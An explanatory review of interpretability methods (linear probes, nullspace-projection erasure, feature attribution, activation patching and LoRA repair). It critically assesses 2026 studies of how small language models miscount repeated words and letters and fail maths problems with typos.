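Jiang checked this on small networks of several types, trained on three tasks: tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), tracking how deeply brackets are nested, and combining a series of permutations. After deleting one direction from the activations, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe could still read the depth just as well.

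Deleting random directions with a similar variance did almost no damage, so the drop shows that the networks were sensitive to this direction in particular. But they might have solved the task if later layers had been trained to read another copy of the depth, and the single deletion can't show whether they needed the depth itself.

### Erasing every readable direction

A better test repeats the deletion until nothing is left to read. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, works like this:

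1. Train a probe for the property and delete its direction (or directions, if the property has more than two values).
2. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
3. Continue until a new probe does no better than the baseline.
4. Delete all of these directions together while the model runs, and measure its accuracy.

The final activation is $h' = h - \sum_i (h \cdot u_i)\,u_i$, where $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span all the deleted directions. In the two-coordinate example, the first round deletes one copy of $y$ and the second deletes the other, so no copy remains for the third.

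#### Grammar in BERT

Elazar and colleagues based amnesic probing on this procedure. They erased a grammatical property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The intact model did so 94% of the time. Removing many directions can be harmful regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

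| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| Names | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Part of speech | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |

Part of speech clearly matters for BERT's predictions. After it was erased, BERT sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A linear probe could easily read where phrases start, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing grammatical role cut BERT's accuracy to 7%, but this is much weaker evidence than it looks. The erasure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 at random also destroys nearly everything.

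In these tests BERT could see the word it had to output. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 58% before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases end lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so the effect is small but not zero. Erasing phrase boundaries also had a larger effect in the middle layers. BERT may therefore use this information early on and only carry it along afterwards, in which case a probe at the last layer detects information that BERT no longer uses.

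Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to the model. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee importance.

Erasure can also remove too much, because the deleted directions may carry other information correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered for most properties, though not for grammatical role. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) recommends two more targeted methods. Mean projection deletes the difference between the class averages, the $\delta$ above, and LEACE is designed to make the smallest change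 that leaves a property linearly unreadable.

#### Parity in two pretrained models

Jiang applied iterative nullspace projection to two pretrained models after fine-tuning them on parity. One was Pythia-160M, a small transformer. The other was Mamba-130M, which passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Jiang measured the relative loss of accuracy,

$$L = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{erased}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

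which is 0 if the model does as well as before and 1 if it is reduced to guessing.

| Model | One direction deleted | Readable directions erased | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.0002 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

If a model starts at 99% accuracy, a relative loss of 0.71 takes it to about 64%, while guessing would give 50%. A researcher who ran only the single deletion would have concluded that neither model used the parity that a probe could read from it, but the fuller erasure reverses that conclusion.

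The erasures took place in the last few layers, where a large loss is unsurprising. Very little computation follows, and the output layer is itself a linear readout, so it can't do much once the answer is no longer linearly readable. The experiment is therefore a good check on the method, because the model must be using something at that point and the single deletion did not remove it. It is weaker evidence about whether the model uses readable information in its middle layers.

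The size of the losses is also uncertain. Across four fine-tuning runs, their standard deviation was 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. Jiang stopped after removing 256 of the 768 possible directions, and new probes could still read parity with 54% accuracy in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions from Pythia caused a relative loss of 0.42, compared with 0.92 for removing the readable ones.

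All of these tasks are small and artificial, and the method removes only what a linear probe can read. For example, after 23 deletions in the last layer of one of Jiang's four-layer Mamba networks, a new probe did no better than chance, but the network still solved parity as well as before. Since only the output stage comes after that layer, the layer must still have contained the answer in a form the probe missed.

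### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

A probe's direction usually combines many features, and some of them may matter to the model more than others. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this by showing Gemma 2 9B factual statements and instructing it to judge them incorrectly. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, while the model's answers were factually right 40% of the time.

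They used a sparse autoencoder to write the probe's score as a sum over features:

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i),$$

where $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is and $d_i$ is its direction. They then ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in $f_i$ would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common.

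| What was removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| 16 features that ranked high on both alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The title somewhat overstates these results. The probe's direction did affect answers, and the second row accounts for how active each feature is without using the model's answers. Choosing features by alignment alone is what failed. Inactive features can't fully explain this failure, because removing the best-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features that ranked high on both lists.

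Removing features didn't make the model honest. It had originally answered "True" to 710 of 800 sampled statements, so much of its behaviour looks like a default answer rather than a deliberate reversal of the facts. When the researchers removed the 16 features from both lists, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These features therefore help to produce the answer "True", whether or not it is correct.

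Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For 50 prompts per concept, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's most likely next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one group.

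Removing the probe-only features changed none of the top tokens, except for truthfulness in Gemma, where it changed 25%. For toxicity in Gemma, for example, the top tokens stayed the same even though the average probe score fell from 103 to 41. Removing the output-only features changed all of the top tokens, except for reasoning in Gemma, where it changed 92%. It barely affected the probes.

The design makes this contrast likely. Output-only features are defined as those that support the current token, and Gemma had roughly two to four times as many of them as probe-only features. Removing random sets of features of the same sizes would help show how much of the effect comes from the number of features removed. The next token may also be unrelated to the concept. For example, a model can continue a report about a toxic message with "removed" whether or not its toxicity feature is active.

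Truthfulness, the concept most relevant to wrong answers, gave the least clear separation. In Gemma, removing the features common to both groups lowered the truthfulness score by 93% and changed 67% of the top tokens. In Llama, the truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so the lack of any effect from its roughly 11 probe-only features means little.

### Readable from early in training

A property may also become readable long before the model can use it. Xun's *Lagged Coupling* (2026) used probes to read a target property from six Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. Its four task types included prompts with distractors and prompts whose right answer conflicted with what the model had learned to expect.

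The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint tested. The models' own answers became accurate much later. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answers started at 0.52, close to chance, and reached 0.91 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the model's activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions. Of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, 43 showed no clear effect. Four showed a negative effect, all in the first 2,000 steps, and one showed a positive effect that had disappeared by the next checkpoint. With 48 tests at this threshold, about two would show an effect by chance. According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but Xun did not find a reliable causal effect.

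The early negative effects may come from the size of the intervention. At step 1,000, the typical activation along the probe's direction in the largest model was 0.04, so adding a vector of length 1 shifted it by about 26 times that amount. By the end of training, the typical value was 2.2, so the same vector was less than half of it. Xun tried other strengths and found no improvement in the cases with no clear effect.

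Probes that were near-perfect after so little training may also have been reading the wording of the prompt. If the wording reveals the property, even an untrained network will pass much of that information on, and running the same probe on an untrained copy would show how much. Adding a single direction has the same weakness as deleting one. If the model reads the second copy in $h = (y, y)$, changing the first won't affect its answer. Xun's results are good evidence that a probe's direction is often a poor way to control a model, but they don't show that the model makes no use of the property. A smaller repetition with OLMo 2 models gave similar results, though Xun rates it as weak evidence.

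Some interventions may fail only because the probe is poor. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Deleting directions that scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, even though the 0.632 score was statistically better than chance. Deleting one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of such changes by 4.8 percentage points. The comparison is small and spans different models, but it shows that predicting behaviour better than chance is weak evidence that a direction explains it.

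### What a probe can add to the study of a failure

One run of the model per prompt provides the activations for probing every layer, and fitting a linear classifier to them takes little computation. Patching each attention head of GPT-2 small separately takes 144 further runs per prompt. It therefore makes sense to probe first, to see where a property is readable, and then intervene only on the more promising layers.

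The layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily the best one to intervene on. In Jiang's bracket experiments with Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. If an intervention at one layer fails, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) recommends removing a larger set of directions. This was inconclusive in one of its models, because removing 16 directions also damaged unrelated abilities.

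More importantly for studying failures, a probe can show that information is still present in the model when the answer is wrong. Gemma's activations separated true statements from false ones, though its answers mostly didn't. Some uses of probes don't depend on the model using the information. For example, a probe that reliably predicts wrong answers can warn a user even if its direction has no causal effect.

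A probe supports a claim about failures only if it works on the failed runs. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a probe for the correct answer is also 95% accurate. The probe may match the model's answer every time, in which case it is wrong on all 50 failures. Researchers should therefore report the probe's accuracy on failures separately, as some have done for models that miscount words.

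If the probe does work there, erasure could help distinguish information that the model doesn't use from information that it uses but overrides. Suppose the right answer's logit is 2 below the wrong answer's in the failed runs. If erasing the readable answer widens the gap to 5, the information was narrowing the gap by 3, but something else outweighed it. If the gap stays at 2, the model probably wasn't using the linearly readable information at that layer. The comparison needs random deletions of the same size, and a new probe to confirm that the answer is no longer readable.

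## What do probing and ablation each say about one failure, the miscounting of repeated words?

In a study from May 2026, Venkatesh concludes roughly that when models miscount ten repetitions of "apple", an MLP block keeps a finished count from reaching the output. The study provides only half of the evidence needed for this conclusion. Its probes read the count almost perfectly, but no ablation made a model answer "10". The conclusion would be fair if a probe could read "10" from a model that answers "8", and removing one MLP block made that model answer "10".

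### The lists and the answers

Venkatesh tested five small chat models, which had to reply with only an integer. The lists included ten "apple"s, ten different words, and nine "apple"s with one "banana". For the last list, the models had to count the "apple"s.

| Model | Ten "apple"s | Ten "apple"s, with commas | Nine "apple"s and a "banana" | Ten different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
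| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Up to about 30 words, the wrong answers barely depend on the length of the list. Llama-3.2-1B keeps outputting "8" and Llama-3.2-3B keeps outputting "14" on lists of up to 15 words and beyond. On longer lists the answers start to grow, and the 3B model's answers exceed 40 on lists of 35 to 40 words.

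Llama-3.2-3B also miscounts the control list of ten different words, but it counts the comma-separated list correctly, so that list can serve as its matched success instead. Putting each word on a new line or separating the words with vertical bars also corrected this model, even when the instruction stayed the same, so the separator itself makes the difference. The paper contradicts itself on Qwen2.5-1.5B, because it gives the comma version as correct in the main results but later reports a test in which no separator helped.

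Wording matters about as much as format. Venkatesh tried five versions of the instruction on Llama-3.2-3B, and only the original produced "14". Two others produced "8", and two ("How many times does the word…" and "Tally the occurrences…") produced the correct "10". Any mechanism found for "14" therefore applies to only one combination of wording and format.

In Llama-3.2-1B, replacing "apple" with "cat", "the", "a" or "X" still gave "8", but ten copies of the digit 1 or 0 gave "10", and ten copies of 7 gave "9". Venkatesh concludes that the model counts digits correctly. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because one of the three digits gave a wrong answer and all the lists had ten items. A model that has just read a row of 1s or 0s might favour "10" without counting.

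The two larger Qwen models count correctly when the list repeats a single word but fail when it also contains a "banana". Venkatesh describes this as a failure to act on the "banana", which receives extra attention in 10 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers. That description fits the 3B model's answer of "10", which would be right if every word were "apple", but not the 7B model's answer of "8".

One explanation for the miscounting is that attention collapses onto a few of the identical words. Venkatesh measured how evenly the last token's attention spreads over the list and found an average entropy of 2.04 to 2.17 on the ten "apple"s. Perfectly even attention would give 2.30, so collapse is an unlikely cause. The attention sinks that stop models from repeating a word appear only after hundreds of repetitions. But the published comparison is between the repeated list and the intruder list, and the failing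 models miscount both. A comparison with a list they count correctly would have been more informative.

### What the probes could have read

Venkatesh trained a ridge-regression probe for each layer, on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. There were 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 copies of the word. Each probe learned from 12 of them and predicted the count in the thirteenth, and this was repeated for every prompt. The score is

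$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (n_i - \hat n_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - \bar n)^2},$$

where $n_i$ is the true count, $\hat n_i$ the prediction and $\bar n$ the average count. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe's $R^2$ was −0.17 before the first layer and above 0.99 from the first layer onward. Venkatesh takes this jump as a sign that the network computes the count. $R^2$ was 0.997 at layer 14, where the wrong answer takes over. At the corresponding layers, it was 0.95 to 0.98 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.977 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

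The −0.17 says nothing about counting, however. All 13 prompts end in the same token, so before the first layer the probe receives the same vector 13 times. The best it can do is predict the average of the other 12 counts, which makes each error 13/12 times that count's distance from the overall average. The score must then be

$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{12}\right)^2 \approx -0.17.$$

Any property at all would have scored badly there.

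The near-perfect probe scores after the first layer could also come from something as simple as one attention head that attends equally to every token. In a prompt with $n$ "apple"s and 60 other tokens, the "apple"s would receive a share $n/(n+60)$ of that head's attention, which is 4.8% for three "apple"s and 20% for fifteen. Over that range, the share grows almost linearly with $n$, and a straight-line fit explains 99.8% of its variation.

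In these prompts, the number of "apple"s, the length of the list and the position of the last token all increase together, so a probe can't distinguish between them. When the list contains only "apple"s, its length is the right answer, so a model could use it. But the model would still have to convert a signal that grows with the prompt into the answer "10", and the probe doesn't show that it does.

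Venkatesh emphasizes that the probe was more accurate on lists of repeated words than on lists of different words. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, its average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words, so the count seems to be clearer for the lists the model miscounts. But a probe that detects length would show the same pattern, because repeated lists differ only in length, whereas each longer list of different words also adds a new word, which changes the activations in ways unrelated to the count.

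Testing on a left-out prompt doesn't remove the problem, because nearly every left-out count has neighbours on both sides, which makes the test easier. When Ait Hou and colleagues left one count out of the middle of the training data for their probes on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, over 70% of predictions were correct after rounding. But probes trained on lists of 3 to 10 words and tested on lists of 11 to 15 predicted about 9.9 for every list and never got one right.

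### Probes with better controls

Ait Hou and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses by using 520 lists of varied words and looking separately at the lists each model miscounted. Probes recovered the true count for 85 to 96% of the miscounted lists, compared with about 7% with shuffled labels. Probes trained to predict the model's own answer were right only 40 to 76% of the time, so the first probes were not just detecting what the model was about to output. But the lists used common, single-token words, and length still rose with count.

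*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* separates the count from prompt length. Garcia built 4,320 prompts that independently varied the number of animals, the number of distractors, the length of the passage and the spacing. The probes scored about 0.99 with real labels and −0.04 with shuffled labels. Another probe, at the last token of the prompt in an early layer of Qwen3-8B, scored 0.993. Information about the count, and not just prompt length, can therefore reach the position where the model answers. These results don't show whether this also happens in a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

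*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) has the most thorough controls. Dai and Fan asked 205 models to count identical items and found that every model whose limit they could determine lost count, typically after about 50 items and at most after 627. Newer models therefore share the weakness, though most of them can easily count ten "apple"s. Dai and Fan then examined the internals of six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

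In one experiment, they mixed the target item with distractors so that the count and the length varied independently. Separate probes recovered both, along nearly perpendicular directions. The count probes had an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.99, but their rounded estimates were exactly right in only 19 to 29% of cases. More importantly for the lists of "apple", probes trained on lists of identical items, as Venkatesh's were, did not work on the mixed lists.

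Dai and Fan also moved the last token's activation along the probe's count direction on lists that the models could still count, and the answers hardly ever changed. Copying the whole last-layer activation from another run carried over that run's answer, and still did after they reset the count direction to its original value. So even when these models count correctly, the answer doesn't come from the direction that a probe finds at the last token.

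This is a problem for the idea of an intercepted count. If a successful answer doesn't depend on that direction, finding it intact in a failed run doesn't mean that the right answer was on its way to the output. In three of the six models, the count did affect the answer at an earlier stage. Shifting it at the items' own positions, around the middle of the network, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item of shift. In the other three, the answer barely moved. All six models are far larger than the ones that miscount ten "apple"s, so the small models could work differently, but nobody has reported the same edits on them.

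Probes don't always find a count in a failed run. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of speech models that lose track of repeated words, compares its probes with a predictor given only the length, the baseline missing here. It reports that in two of its models the count was partly readable up to 32 repetitions, but from 48 onward the probes did no better than a constant guess. In that range the count seems to be missing, at least in linear form.

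### Where the wrong answer appears

Venkatesh next used the logit lens to find the depth at which each model's answer becomes fixed. In the three models that miscount, the wrong number ranks first and stays there from 85 to 93% of the network's depth. No digit ranks first before about 75 to 81% of the depth, so any answer, right or wrong, can emerge only in the last few layers, which makes the agreement between models less striking.

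To find which component makes the change, Venkatesh applied the lens in each layer before attention, between attention and the MLP block, and after the MLP block. If the leading number changes between the last two readings, the MLP block changed it. In Llama-3.2-1B this happens in layer 14. In Llama-3.2-3B, "14" appears in layer 22, and the MLP block replaces it with "10" in layer 24 and restores it in layer 26. The table gives the leading number just before and just after the MLP block for lists of different lengths.

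| Copies of the word | Llama-3.2-1B, layer 14 | Llama-3.2-3B, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5, then 5 | 6, then 7 |
| 8 | 12, then 8 | not reported |
| 9 | 12, then 8 | 8, then 8 |
| 10 | 12, then 8 | 10, then 14 |
| 11 | not reported | 10, then 14 |
| 12 | 12, then 8 | 10, then 14 |
| 15 | 12, then 8 | not reported |

In the smaller model, the lens gives "12" for every list of 8 to 15 words, while the probe reads the length of the same lists almost perfectly. The two results are compatible, because the lens misses anything that the output layer doesn't read. But it's hard to call what happens in layer 14 the overwriting of a correct count. With ten "apple"s the block replaces one wrong number with another, and with eight it replaces a wrong number with the right one. ("10" is among the five leading tokens from layer 14 on, but never gets to the top.)

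The larger model fits the description better, because on a list of ten "apple"s its leading number changes from the correct "10" to "14". But "10" also leads before the block on lists of 11 and 12, so it may be a rough estimate that happens to be right for ten. In the table, the 3B model's leading number before the block rises from 6 to 8 to 10, which doesn't fit Venkatesh's argument that the block receives the same input whatever the count and so cannot be counting. At seven words, the block corrects a "6" to a "7". The block may usually refine an estimate and go wrong on longer lists, rather than impose a fixed answer.

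The lens is less informative for Qwen2.5-1.5B because this model splits "10" into two tokens and the lens shows only the first, "1", which could begin any number from 10 to 19.

### What happens without the block

Setting the output of the block in layer 14 to zero did not improve Llama-3.2-1B's answer at any list length. The model still answered "8" to lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and it answered "16" to lists of 12 and 15. It also answered "7" to a list of eight, which the intact model counts correctly. The block therefore influences the answer, but these results suggest that it is not the only cause of the miscounting.

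Zeroing is a crude replacement, but it is the only one Venkatesh reports for this model. For Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh reports both setting the layer-26 block's output to zero and replacing it with the block's average output on lists of different words.

| Copies of the word | Answer with the block zeroed | Answer with the block set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
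| 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 |

Both replacements moved the logit difference towards the correct answer at every length. With ten "apple"s, replacing with zero shifted it by 2.25 and replacing with the average shifted it by 3.75, but the model still answered incorrectly both times.

The first of these results shows that the logit lens at one layer does not reliably predict what the model would answer if a later component were removed. Just before layer 26 the lens favours "10", but the model still answers "14" when the block is ablated. The layers after the block must therefore favour "14" too, either all along or in response to the ablation, as in self-repair.

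The last column is the best evidence for Venkatesh's account. The intact model answers "14" for every list of 10 to 15 words, but with the block held at its average, the answers are never off by more than one. The average is the same for every list, so it can't be what makes the answers rise with the length. That information must come from the rest of the network, and the block's normal output must have been masking it. The result at ten words is harder to interpret because the average comes from lists of different words, and the model answers "11" for ten different words. The replacement may therefore have pushed the answer toward "11". That can't be its only effect, because the answers at 9 and 12 are "9" and "13".

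So in the 3B model the block does override useful information, though this could still be the length of the list rather than a count of "apple"s. The block alone doesn't determine the answer. When the instruction begins "How many times does the word", the block still favours "14" over "10", by 1.06 compared with 1.75 under the original wording, but the model answers correctly because something else in the network outweighs the block. With commas, new lines or vertical bars, the block instead favours "10" by 2.1 to 4.1, so the cause of the failure must lie at least partly in earlier layers, which determine the block's input.

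The evidence that the 1B model overrides a count is weak. A count that the model never uses, or a signal for length that no layer turns into a number, would explain the results just as well. There are no ablations for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Tests that would decide between these accounts

Venkatesh did not report the following tests, which are suggestions, but most of them need only prompts that the study already has.

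The easiest test is to apply the probe trained on repeated "apple"s to the list with the "banana". A probe that tracks the number of "apple"s should give 9, and one that tracks length should give 10. Varying the number of other words in lists of fixed length would make the difference between these predictions larger than the probe's usual error. Padding every prompt with filler text to the same number of tokens would show whether the probe relies on the position of the last token.

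The ablation that worked best in the larger model should also be tried on Llama-3.2-1B. The output of its layer 14 block could be replaced with the average output over lists of different words, preferably of many lengths so that the average doesn't favour "10". If the answers then changed with the length of the list, this model would have the same problem as the larger one. If they stayed at "8", we would have to look for the cause in earlier layers.

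In Llama-3.2-3B, the block in layer 22 also promotes "14", and removing it together with the layer-26 block would show how much of the error the two account for. It may be more informative to copy the layer-26 block's output from the run with spaces into the run with commas, which the model gets right. If the answer changed to "14", that output would be enough to cause the error. If it stayed at "10", other differences between the runs would also be needed to cause it.

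### Letter counting

Datta and colleagues had reached a similar account of letter counting a month earlier, in April 2026. They tested 12 models with two to nine billion parameters on 10,000 prompts, balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3 so that guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the chat models scored around 40%. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" by default, while Llama-3.2-3B spread its answers evenly over the three numbers.

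Their probes are better than the ones for repeated words. For each letter, they used up to 1,000 words per count, put them into several sentence templates, and kept every test word out of the training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes were over 90% accurate in the early layers when they read the letters in a single token, above 80% at the last token of the whole word, and below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Some information is evidently lost on the way, but a model that used what was left should do far better than chance, so this loss can't be the whole explanation.

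The researchers decided against control tasks because a probe can't have memorised words it has never seen. That reasonably addresses the worry about memorising, but the probe could still use a shortcut like the one in the "apple" lists. Words with three "i"s tend to be long, so a probe that reads word length would beat chance on new words too. Comparing words of equal length would rule this out. The scores may also overstate how well the probes count, because one of the categories is "none". For a letter with the categories none, one and two, a probe that only detects whether the letter is present, and guesses between one and two when it is, would be right 67% of the time.

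For the late layers, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to track the gap in probability between the wrong answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP block, 9 in the last layer's attention heads and 8 in the last MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block. They interpret this growth as suppression of the correct answer.

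The measure can't establish suppression, because the sample contains only mistakes. When the model makes a mistake, the gap has to be positive at the end, and it will be close to zero in any layer where digits have hardly any probability yet. The gap would therefore grow in the late layers even if the model had never worked out the right answer. Suppression would mean that the correct answer had been ahead and its score then fell relative to the alternatives.

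Activation patching gave weaker support. When the researchers patched in the activation of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from the run on the original word, the correct answer became less likely, with an effect of −10 to −15% of the difference between the two runs. They place this head in the final layer, which they number 32, but the model has 36 layers. They also kept only word pairs for which the model already preferred the correct answer. Because the model nearly always answers "1", many of those words will be ones where "1" is correct, so the head might be suppressing the default answer rather than a count. The researchers also traced the attention heads and found none that specialise in carrying letters to the end of the prompt. The restoring effects were mostly below 5% and scattered over many layers.

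Datta and colleagues didn't ablate anything, so their late components haven't been put through the test that the layer-14 block failed. Holding the output of Qwen's last MLP block at its average would be a start, if the results are split by the correct answer. Weakening a tendency to answer "1" will correct some answers for words that contain the letter two or three times and make some wrong for words that contain it once, whether or not the model has counted. There would be reason to think the block had been hiding a count only if the new answers matched the number of times the letter appears in each word.

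## Do different methods blame the same part of the model?

When typos make a model get a maths problem wrong, there are at least three ways to define the layer responsible. It could be the layer whose activations the typos change most, the layer where restoring the original activations brings back the right answer, or the layer where a little extra training repairs the damage. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured all three in the same models and got three different answers.

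Two results about the location of a failure's cause contradict each other only if they predict different outcomes for the same change to the same model, with the same prompts and scoring. By that standard, most published results that appear to disagree address different questions, though a few do contradict each other.

### Three measures of a responsible layer

In August 2026, Labiosa and colleagues added typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, wrong capitals, homophones and speech-like misspellings to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. To measure how far these errors move a model's representations, they averaged the residual stream over all token positions and compared the clean and corrupted versions at each layer $\ell$:

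$$D_\ell = 1 - \cos\left(\bar h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\ \bar h_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}\right).$$

This measure is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. They tested where restoration helps by copying clean activations into one layer at a time and counting how many failed problems the model then got right. They tested where repair works by training LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each adapter covered about five neighbouring layers, and its score was the change in accuracy on corrupted problems.

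In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, the layers that moved most were generally those where patching helped least. The rank correlations were −0.88 and −0.72, where −1 would mean exactly reversed rankings. Of the five main models, only these two passed a check on the patching itself, which required that copying clean activations into every layer at once restore at least 80% of the failed answers. Among the three that failed the check, the correlation was −0.75 for Mistral 7B, near zero for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B.

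The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring layers have very similar activations, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model provides only about three to five independent observations. With five observations, a rank correlation of 0.9 or more in either direction would occur by chance 8% of the time. Their reported p-values, below 0.001, seem too low for so little data.

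In Llama 3, the effect of the typos grows with depth while the benefit of patching shrinks, and these opposite trends are enough to produce a strong negative correlation. Neither trend requires a faulty layer. Copying clean activations into an early layer is almost the same as correcting the typo, because every later layer then works from clean input. A late patch leaves the typo's effects in all the earlier layers, and the model may still use those layers' activations as it writes its solution.

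Phi-3.5 is more puzzling. According to Labiosa and colleagues, typos have a large effect in its early layers, which later layers reduce. Patching also works best in early layers (1 to 8), so the correlation should be positive. The figures are consistent only if the early peak is confined to the first layer or so and the effect then slowly grows again.

They also looked for the depth at which problems the model fails start to differ from those it still solves despite the typos. In Phi-3.5, the size of $D_\ell$ barely distinguished the two groups before about layer 20, and the difference was largest in layers 28 to 32. This is consistent with the patching result, because the typos' effects pass through the early layers whether or not the model goes on to fail. Those layers need not look unusual in failed runs, even though removing the typos' effects there prevents the failure. Jiang similarly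 found that a property was most readable by a probe at one layer, while deleting it did the most harm at another.

### Adapters that did more harm than good

If patching showed where to repair a model, adapters in the early layers should have worked best. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on corrupted problems for the three models whose results Labiosa and colleagues considered usable.

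| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | −12.2 (repeat run) |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers their diagnostics identified are the worst places for an adapter, but their results support only the weaker claim that these layers are not good places for one. In Phi-3.5, patching identified layers 1 to 8, but the worst adapter was on layers 10 to 14. In Qwen, the worst window had been selected as promising using two statistics of the weights and gradients, without patching.

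Their explanation is that an adapter changes the activations in every later layer, even on clean text, so an early adapter can disturb more of the network. The disturbance they measured was largest for the earliest adapters. But adapters in the middle layers caused the largest losses of accuracy, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

The adapter on every layer (last row) did worse than nearly every narrower one and lowered scores on clean problems by 8 to 14 points, even though it could have matched the late adapter by learning to leave all but the last few layers alone. The training itself probably taught the models something harmful, such as a worse way of writing out solutions, and it may have had the most effect in the middle layers. If so, these scores are weak evidence about where damage from typos can be repaired. The learning rate also mattered. Every Mistral adapter did badly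 at the rate the models shared, but one scored about zero when retrained at a lower rate.

One disagreement in this study was a real contradiction. In an earlier version, an adapter on layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5, trained partly to keep activations close to their original values, seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, which made those layers look like the best place for a repair. But the evaluation stopped each answer after 100 tokens, often before the model had reached its final number, and counted unfinished answers as wrong. Adapters that made the model write less therefore looked better than they were. When Labiosa and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and those layers were among the worst places for a repair.

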